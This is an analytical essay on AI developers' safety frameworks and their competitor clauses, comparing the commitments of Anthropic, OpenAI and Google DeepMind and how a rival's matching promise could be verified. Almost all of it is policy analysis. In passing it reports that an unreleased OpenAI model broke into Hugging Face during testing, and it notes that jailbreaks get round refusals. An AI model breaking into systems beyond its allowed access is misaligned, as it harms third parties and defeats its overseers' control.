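# How to verify that rival AI developers have made matching safety commitments

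## Safety frameworks and promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has promised to strengthen its safeguards.

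One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic maintains safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models that may have this ability. Programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content, though trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and it protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against theft.

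The two halves of that list address two separate weaknesses. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, explains both in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Users can often get around a model's trained refusals with the right prompts (a "jailbreak"), and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals entirely with further training. Strong classifiers are of little use if the weights leak.

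Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the decisive experiment would have novices try to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be much help in building a weapon, though good results don't show that it would be.

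### Where frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, promising to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks over the following months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version.

The idea spread beyond those three in May 2024, at an AI summit the United Kingdom and South Korea held in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to define thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. The signatories said that, in the extreme case, they would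 not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

All of this was voluntary at first, and much of it still is. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law. California, New York and the European Union now have rules requiring the largest developers to write and publish such frameworks.

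### Two kinds of condition

Karnofsky calls the ordinary promise in a framework an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. The condition concerns the developer's own model, so the developer holds the evidence and can run as many tests as it likes.

Some frameworks also contain competitor clauses, which are terms whose effect depends on what other developers do. A counterparty is a rival whose commitments decide whether such a clause applies. To apply the clause, the developer needs to know facts about another company, which may have commercial reasons to keep them private and can change them without the developer's consent.

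Even the first kind of condition has proved hard to settle. Anthropic reports that once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, which it could do because the burden of extra caution was tolerable. A developer that is unsure about a rival has no such safe default. It may hold back alone if it wrongly believes the rival has committed, or race against a company that was ready to wait if it wrongly believes the opposite.

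### The argument for waiting on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy, dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and explained why it would make safeguards it considers necessary conditional on what others do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also doubted that any company could, without government help, reach the highest levels of security, which are meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. The rest of its reasoning concerned a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but all end up worse off than they could have been.

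An example with two companies is enough to show the structure. Each can hold back, by delaying a model until its safeguards are ready, or press on without waiting. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for a company by its own judgment, counting both the danger to the world and the company's place in the market.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 0, B: 3 |
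| **A presses on** | A: 3, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A does best to do whatever B does, holding back if B holds back (4 against 3) and pressing on if B presses on (2 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. Both companies prefer the outcome in which they both hold back, and each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. If A gives probability *p* to B's holding back, then holding back is worth 4*p* to A and pressing on is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should hold back when *p* is above two thirds. Good evidence about B can therefore change what A does, which is the reason to seek it.

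If the reward for pressing on alone in that case rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which pressing on is the better choice whatever the other company does. A could then exploit proof that B will hold back, and the two can reach the good outcome only through promises that bind each while the other complies. If instead the value of holding back alone rises from 0 to anything above 2, restraint is the better choice whatever B does, and A doesn't need a competitor clause.

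Determining which game AI developers are really in requires evidence that a table of invented numbers cannot provide. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that advance capabilities while safety improves at a fixed, independent rate. Once capabilities run ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. Under some conditions, including one on how the firms discount future profits, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever. If the firms also counted the losses to everyone else, they would race in fewer cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that researchers have also run experiments on the choice between safer and riskier development under competition, but cautions that how far such work applies to real developers depends on the conditions it assumes. Liability,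 coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the result, so the effect of competition has to be shown case by case.

### The contested premise

The argument depends on the zero in the table, which is the value of holding back alone. A company could assign a low value there for purely commercial reasons, but Anthropic makes the stronger claim that holding back alone also leaves the world worse off.

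Few would dispute that one company's restraint has limited effect if its rivals show none. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a person who wants help with a weapon will go to the company that guards its model poorly. Anthropic goes further and argues that lone restraint can be harmful, because if careful developers stop while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that this situation has not yet arisen, so nobody has observed the harm.

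Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since offered some evidence on why being in front might help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top" and thinks a leading developer influences its rivals more than a trailing one does. But he grants that a trailing developer still has some influence, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". These concessions suggest that a careful developer loses some of its influence when it slips to second place and that the field may slow a little, which does not show that the world would be less safe.

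The main objection is that the premise excuses racing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing towards more powerful AI in order to lead on safety, Anthropic induces others to race too, and that this is a bad bargain if the safety standard at the "top" is far too low. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can also conclude that it must not fall behind them, and if several do, they will all race while believing they are justified.

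Anthropic's own conduct suggests that a developer's willingness to act alone depends on how much it must give up. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, which Amodei called a costly delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did this without waiting for a rival to move first, so it does not treat every lone delay as self-defeating. But a six-week delay, with smaller-scale research continuing, is a weak test of what a long halt would do. In the same essay Amodei said that only law could secure widespread compliance, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

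Critics also object that a single holdout can release a company from a promise that depends on every competitor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post of December 2026, calls an earlier conditional pledge by Anthropic "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This worry is fair, but it has less force where the promise depends only on the few companies close to the same capability, provided that someone can establish what those companies have promised.

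### Absolute and marginal risk

The same dispute arises over how to measure risk. Absolute risk is the danger that a developer's systems pose with its safeguards in place, regardless of what anyone else has released. Marginal risk is the danger that those systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. Anthropic's original policy aimed to keep absolute risk at an acceptable level. A developer that measures marginal risk instead can justify going ahead with a dangerous model by pointing out that equally dangerous ones are already available.

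Suppose five developers each offer a model that would, on its own, create a 2 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and an attacker needs only one of the five. Each model's absolute risk is 2 per cent, but its marginal risk is close to zero because the attacker could use any of the other four. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that its model adds almost no risk, even though the 2 per cent risk remains until all five act.

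This is why some researchers fear that relative measures will let developers' standards fall together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found such measures in several frameworks and records this concern. It also reports the reply of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Both points seem right. In the five-developer case, a developer that adopts the fixed standard alone is penalised for doing so, but if all five use the relative standard, nobody is responsible for the total.

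Anthropic tries to limit the harm from marginal-risk arguments, which justify proceeding on the grounds that a developer adds little to the total risk. It says it will acknowledge high absolute risk in its published risk reports even where its own contribution is small. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Where industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an argument, it must also set out what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. The accuracy of any developer's marginal-risk estimate is limited by what it knows about its rivals.

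### Text, adherence and adequacy

Suppose company A has promised to delay a model if company B is under a similar obligation. B could be committed in three senses, and it may meet one but not another.

Verifying a matching commitment can mean checking whether a rival's framework contains it, which takes careful reading. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, said that if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". This wording includes a promise to pause but lets the company implement additional protocols instead. Frameworks also change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic made later coordination between developers harder by withdrawing promises people had relied on, since a counterparty must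 now ask how long any wording will last.

Verification also has to cover whether B does what its framework says. Tech Trenches observes of Anthropic's six-week delay that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. A public framework may therefore govern conduct that outsiders cannot see. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. By design, the review does not judge substantive outcomes, so a clean result would show that Anthropic followed those procedures but not whether they were any good.

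The last of these, adequacy, is whether the risk would stay acceptably low if B did everything its framework says. The companies that signed at Seoul distinguished adequacy from adherence when they undertook to explain what part outsiders play in judging each. Adequacy is the hardest of the three to settle. The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk, linking capabilities to those levels or choosing the right safeguards. Two developers can keep identical commitments, each getting what it asked of the other, and still leave the public facing an unacceptable risk.

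## What existing competitor clauses say

A relaxation clause lets a developer lower its safeguards when rivals lack comparable ones, while a matching clause raises a developer's duties when rivals have strong safeguards. Anthropic's policy contained relaxation clauses from 2023 and moved to matching clauses in February 2026. OpenAI adopted a relaxation clause in April 2025. Applying any of these clauses requires knowing what triggers it, how strong the evidence must be, who decides, and what the developer then must or may do. The clauses differ widely on all four points, and several leave one or more unstated.

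### Anthropic's emergency exception of 2023

Anthropic's first policy allowed one exception to its promise to pause, listed among the rules for updating the document. In "a situation of extreme emergency", Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, in a case where AI would be useful in stopping it. Anthropic would first consult governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

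A commercial rival with weak safeguards would not have met this test. Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline, so it could move a model to a lower safety level if, for example, biological defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, which ruled out the most obvious way around the test. Anthropic wrote that just because those models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In 2023 the company therefore explicitly rejected the marginal-risk argument that later versions of its policy allow.

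### The broader clause of version 2

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how Anthropic widened the exception in the policy's second version, which took effect in October 2024. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment had already suggested that early policies include an escape clause, letting a developer stop complying if someone who was not complying came close to building more capable models.

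As it stood in May 2025, Anthropic's competitor clause applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic "might decide to lower" the safeguards its own policy required, on the grounds that doing so would add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

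The clause set no standard of evidence. A forecast about a single rival was enough, and Anthropic did not specify how confident it had to be. The clause was a footnote to the rule on changing the policy. Under that rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A decision to lower safeguards would presumably have followed the same process.

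Anthropic also assumed that lowering its safeguards would add little risk, which was the step that most needed checking. This would be true only if the people who might misuse its model could already get equally good help from the rival's. If the rival's model was weaker in the relevant field, harder to use or available to fewer people, lowering the safeguards could have added a great deal of risk. The footnote set no minimum level for safeguards, so Anthropic could in principle have dropped to the rival's level or below it.

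### OpenAI's four conditions

The relaxation clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more narrowly written. OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's capacity to improve itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical need them even during development. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models and promised to halt further development until it had.

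The clause covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It has assessed that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
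- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

These conditions fix most of the weaknesses in Anthropic's second version. OpenAI has to confirm that an event has happened instead of forecasting it, and has to check the effect on overall risk instead of presuming that it is small. The last condition also stops two companies from taking turns citing each other to weaken their safeguards. If company A's safeguards rate 10 out of 10 and company B's rate 8, A can cite B as a reason to drop to 9, but B can't then cite A, because A's safeguards are still stronger. The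 condition gives less protection if a third company, C, releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 2. A and B could then both drop to 3 if each judged that C's model had already created most of the risk.

To decide whether a model is dangerous in biology or chemistry, OpenAI compares the help the model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, before any of today's models existed. A rival's release can therefore affect only what OpenAI does about the danger, not make OpenAI's own model count as less dangerous. In Anthropic's current policy, one threshold for biological and chemical weapons similarly refers, as an example, to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

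In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its April 2025 framework, saying the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. The April 2025 text is therefore an uncertain guide to what OpenAI would do now. The most important condition to look for in any replacement is that OpenAI must publicly acknowledge relaxing its safeguards, because otherwise rivals might never find out.

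A framework can also depend on rivals without containing a clause of this kind. Williams and Freund count eleven companies besides Anthropic with safety frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found relative measures of risk in several. Under such a measure, a company's own duties can shrink each time a rival releases a dangerous model, without anyone having to confirm the change, announce it or vote on it. A counterparty will find this harder to interpret than an explicit clause, because the company's promise can weaken without any change to its text.

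### The three scenarios of version 3

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping the relaxation clause and adding an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The appendix has three scenarios, given here as they stood in version 3.4 in July 2026.

| Scenario | What sets it off | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead** | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
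| **Competitors have strong safety measures** | Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as its "best efforts" can establish it, and delay as needed until it does |
| **General upleveling** | Anthropic has "strong evidence" that one competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay |

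Both duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, a high threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to keep accelerating. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, models advance ninefold, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold advance.

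Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic has this difficulty even though it holds its own models' training records and can observe their effect on its staff. Both duties to delay also require it to judge whether competitors have reached the same level or soon will.

The lead scenario depends only on how capable competitors' models are, not on their safeguards. Anthropic gives up the least by holding back when nobody is close behind, so this is where it can most easily promise to delay. It takes on the duty only on clear evidence that it is ahead, but the duty ends once it stops believing that its lead is significant. When a rival catches up, the promise lapses, and whether another replaces it depends on the rival's safeguards.

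The replacement is the scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures, which comes closest to a promise to wait if others wait. It covers every competitor at or near the highly capable level, so it doesn't apply if even one of them is careless. A careless company further behind has no effect, which partly answers the complaint that a single holdout anywhere can release Anthropic from its promise.

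Anthropic's duty to match a competitor can depend on what counts as "soon". Suppose Anthropic and company B both have highly capable models, and B can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Company C can make no such argument and is nine months from having such a model. If nine months counts as soon, the condition isn't met because of C, and Anthropic has no duty to match B. If it doesn't, B is the only relevant competitor, and Anthropic must match B's safeguards or delay. The lead scenario doesn't apply in either case, because B already has a highly capable model. Anthropic has not defined "soon" or explained how "strong evidence" differs from "clear evidence".

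This scenario also depends on what competitors can show about their safety, regardless of what they have promised. A rival could satisfy it with excellent safeguards and no commitment to keep them, and a firm promise to delay might not be enough if the rival had not yet worked out how to make its model safe.

General upleveling covers the widest range of cases but has the weakest consequence. It needs only one competitor and one safeguard, and it can apply today because it is not limited to highly capable models. The cost condition is sensible, since a safeguard that is cheap for a company with few users might be unaffordable for one with many, but it requires Anthropic to establish another fact about a competitor's business.

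The policy's recommendations for the whole industry also depend on rivals, though less explicitly. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop theft by the most dangerous actors who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime need not protect their model weights from each other, so proof that a rival is bound would make security less expensive and reduce what a developer loses by waiting.

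### What happens when Anthropic cannot tell

Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to determine whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgment. It hopes competitors will invest in demonstrating their safety in ways outsiders can understand, as it intends to do itself. The appendix does not specify who makes the judgment. Elsewhere, the policy assigns the Responsible Scaling Officer to interpret and apply it, and leaves decisions about developing and releasing models to the chief executive and that officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, but the policy does not require similar approval for a finding that the evidence about competitors is insufficient.

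"Best efforts" applies only to how Anthropic measures competitors' safeguards once it has accepted that the scenario applies. The appendix does not oblige the company to look for evidence that would trigger the scenario.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, regards these commitments as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thinks a robust solution to the coordination problem would need a different mechanism. He argues that a company can rarely know the state of its competitors' safeguards or even how capable their models are, especially those they use internally or are still training. A promise to pause unless it had positive evidence about competitors could therefore commit Anthropic to a major sacrifice that nobody thought wise. He still expects the commitments to have some force if others take the same approach. If Anthropic found a way to give strong assurance against catastrophe from AI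 systems with harmful goals of their own, he expects it would publicise this and offer to show privately any evidence it couldn't publish.

None of the three scenarios prevents Anthropic from being more careful. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, and the July version adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But neither addition promises a pause that a competitor could rely on when deciding whether to wait for Anthropic.

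### Opposite defaults

Williams and Freund say the main change between versions 2 and 3 is the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors failed to adopt similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will add the stronger ones only if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead.

The difference between the two kinds of clause matters mainly when a company can't tell whether its rivals are careful. If it can tell, either kind can lead to strong safeguards among careful rivals and weaker ones among careless rivals.

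| What the developer knows about its rivals | Under a relaxation clause | Under a matching clause |
|---|---|---|
| They have strong safeguards | It keeps its high safeguards | It must raise its safeguards |
| They have weak safeguards | It may lower its safeguards | It may stay at its lower level |
| Too little to judge | It keeps its high safeguards | It may stay at its lower level |

Anthropic expects to face the situation in the bottom row often. Each type of clause already contains an answer to whether a rival's silence should count against that rival.

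The starting point also affects who wants to investigate. A developer with a relaxation clause that finds its safeguards expensive has a commercial reason to prove that its rivals are careless, and OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation guards against the developer reaching that conclusion too easily. Under a matching clause, the same developer benefits commercially if it never finds strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Its rivals may want the evidence found, since they gain if the developer delays. A matching clause is therefore safer when rivals can present their evidence to the developer than when the developer has to find it.

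Version 3 is firmer than the version it replaced in one respect, because Anthropic now promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the relevant chemical and biological risks whatever its competitors do. The old clause could let Anthropic relax any of its required safeguards, so all of its commitments were, as Williams and Freund observe, conditional in principle. The conditional safeguards are now the more demanding ones Anthropic would need later, such as security that can stop states from stealing its models.

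### The dispute over version 3

Karnofsky's defence is that the unconditional promise was a mistake. He thinks a company should not commit in advance to pausing alone, because it can't reliably describe when that would help and some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also thinks the old policy damaged Anthropic's judgment of its own models. As Williams and Freund describe the problem, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. Karnofsky believes no AI company would have paused for long because of such a policy anyway, and that it was better to be open about that.

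The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic had led people to expect something else. One recalls its employees saying that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. Another claims that many people relied on the promise, including in career decisions. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of this. He adds that he always expected large revisions, that a voluntary pause was never a core aim of the project, and that its early descriptions discussed escape clauses. The critics answer that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the promise when the time comes to keep it.

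Checking the dates settles much of this disagreement. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause, promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to, and excluded other companies' models from its measure of danger. In announcing the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. The policy's only exception was for something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. People were right to read this as a promise that held regardless of ordinary competition.

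After October 2024 they had a weaker case, because the relaxation clause was in the text. But the clause was in a footnote to the rule on amendments, while Anthropic opened the same document by describing its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would have missed the condition, though a careful reader could have found it. Williams and Freund similarly conclude that the company gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it.

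Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite, and they still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They grew more favourable after comparing Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could have dropped the pledge and explained why, which they prefer. They also value the upleveling commitment and would like other companies to copy it.

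The comparison is more persuasive about honesty than about incentives. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that it adds little to the existing risk, so it has a reason to make that argument even when it is untrue. The argument must now appear in a published report, which may need the board's approval. This is a real check, but the company still writes the report, and outside review is currently compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

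Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause under the old pledge, so its loss mattered less to them. Their more serious concern is that the many companies that modeled their policies on Anthropic's may now cite its example to weaken their own commitments without adding its new reports. If they do, fewer competitors will have strong safety measures, and Anthropic's duty to match them will apply less often.

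## When two commitments count as matching

To apply any of these clauses, someone has to decide whether a rival's promise is similar enough to count. A rival's promise matches if it would restrain the rival about as much, in the same circumstances, as the promise that depends on it. If company A will delay a model only while company B is under a similar obligation, B's promise can be stricter than A's and still satisfy A, even though A's promise wouldn't satisfy B.

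Even finding the right text to compare can be hard, because OpenAI has two frameworks in force at once. One is the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI wrote the other, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws, including California's and the EU's. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond the law. A counterparty can therefore rely on the narrower Frontier Governance Framework, which a regulator may enforce, or on the broader Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite on its own and has already begun to change.

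### The parts of a commitment

A commitment to hold back a model or add safeguards has six parts: the risk it covers, the capability threshold that triggers it, the models in scope, the action it requires, the discretion the developer keeps, and the developer's right to revise it. One developer's commitment can fall short of its rival's in any of these parts.

Risk, threshold and scope determine when the promise applies. A promise about biological weapons doesn't cover a model's ability to break into computer networks, and a promise with a very high threshold may never take effect. Scope matters most for models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review each time a model is about to move to the next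 stage. A rival's promise that begins at public release doesn't cover the two earlier stages, though a model can do harm before release, as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did during testing.

The required action may be to stop training, delay a release, install a particular safeguard or only publish a report. Discretion is whatever the developer may decide for itself, including how sure it must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the April 2025 version, criticizes that version for setting no level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The right to revise covers who can change the promise, how much notice they must give and whether a change can apply to a model already in training.

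A strong part of a commitment can't make up for a weak one. A promise to halt all training is worth little if no model is likely to reach the threshold that triggers it, or if the company can delete the promise just before one does. It is therefore better to compare what the commitments would require in a specific event than to score each part and take the average. If a model passed a particular biology test in March, for example, what would each company have to do, who could exempt it, and would the promise still be in force in June?

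### Same words, same safeguards or same risk

Two commitments can match in their wording, in the safeguards they produce or in the risk that remains. Commitments that match in one of these ways can differ greatly in the others. In a hypothetical case, Company A promises "strong safeguards" before it releases any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. It keeps the promise with a classifier that blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and it is looking for a rival with a matching commitment.

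| Company | Promise and safeguard | Dangerous requests a year | Share blocked | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Strong safeguards"; a good classifier | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| B | A's sentence word for word; a poor classifier | 1,000 | 60% | 400 |
| C | Different wording; A's classifier | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |
| D | Different wording; no classifier, but only vetted laboratories get access | 50 | 0% | 50 |

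If A compares wording, its match is B. If it compares safeguards, its match is C, which uses the same classifier but has far more users. If it compares the remaining risk, its match is D, which has no classifier.

Real competitor clauses don't all use the same sense of matching. OpenAI's relaxation clause depends on whether a rival has comparable safeguards, while Anthropic's strongest matching clause refers to overall risk reduction. Wording is the easiest to check, since anyone can compare two documents. To compare the remaining risk, A would have to know who uses D's model and what they ask for. I think risk is still the right standard, because the public bears it and because a standard based on safeguards would penalise a company for finding a better method.

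Two commitments can leave equal risk and still require one company to give up much more than the other, which matters when a clause is meant to stop careful developers from losing ground. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. That would barely affect a company with spare chips, but one short of chips might have to delay its next model. A therefore also needs to ask whether keeping the promise would ever require its rival to give up anything.

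### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Biological weapons are a good test case because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for them. The table uses Anthropic's policy as of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

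| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, on the shared ground |
| Capability threshold | Significant help to people with a basic technical background | Meaningful help to similar novices in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Anthropic and OpenAI nearly; Google DeepMind partly |
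| Models in scope | Models that may have the ability | Releases, and significant agents in internal use | External releases | Partly |
| Action required | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A safety case that an internal body accepts | Partly |
| Discretion reserved | Exemptions for trusted users, but a floor that holds whatever rivals do | Leadership decides, and may relax safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones | The company decides, and what it adopts may depend on other developers | No |
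| Right to revise | Can change its own text | Can change its own text | Can change its own text | Yes, and all are weak |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments come closest to matching on the threshold. Both companies ask whether a model would help someone with basic training make a weapon that already exists in some form. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that its "High" level is for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" is for those that could open unprecedented ones. Both companies have also applied their thresholds as a precaution, before establishing that a model had crossed them. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology that July.

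Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources instead of their training. Its threshold could cover an experienced virologist working alone with little money, who would not count as a novice. The reverse is true of a wealthy sect whose members have only undergraduate degrees. Many plausible attackers have both few resources and little training, so a model that crosses one threshold will often cross the others, but a developer could still pass its own test and fail a rival's.

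The commitments require different kinds of action. Anthropic has promised to keep at least a named set of protections in place, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised a result and let their own staff judge whether they have achieved it. Rivals can check named protections more easily. Promising a result can demand more of a company, because it has to keep improving a safeguard that stops working, but only if the staff judging the result are strict.

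Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments would restrain them in much the same way while all the leading companies are careful. They leave the companies different discretion when a rival is careless, which is when a counterparty would most need the commitments to match. Suppose another company releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. OpenAI could relax its own safeguards if it met its four conditions, but Anthropic could not go below its floor without first rewriting its policy.

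The thresholds for AI research are further apart. Anthropic's is met if AI progress doubles in speed and looks likely to keep accelerating. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is whether a model brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. If progress settled at three times its 2024 pace, Anthropic's threshold might be met while OpenAI's test was not. Anthropic's threshold also covers a model that could replace all its researchers at up to about five times the cost, whereas Google DeepMind's test for automated research requires roughly comparable costs. If each company promised to pause at its own threshold, they would therefore stop at different points.

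### Promises that wait for each other

Two perfectly matched promises can still fail to restrain either developer. Suppose A promises to hold back if and only if B does, and B promises to hold back if and only if A does. Together, these promises require only that A and B make the same choice, so both keep their word whether they both hold back or both press on.

Anthropic's matching clause depends on evidence about rivals' safety rather than on their promises, but it can stall in the same way. If all the leading developers copied it, each would have to match its rivals once those rivals could all make a strong argument for their safety, but none would have to make that argument first. Two companies with relaxation clauses start at the better outcome, because both keep strong safeguards until one finds that the other has dropped them.

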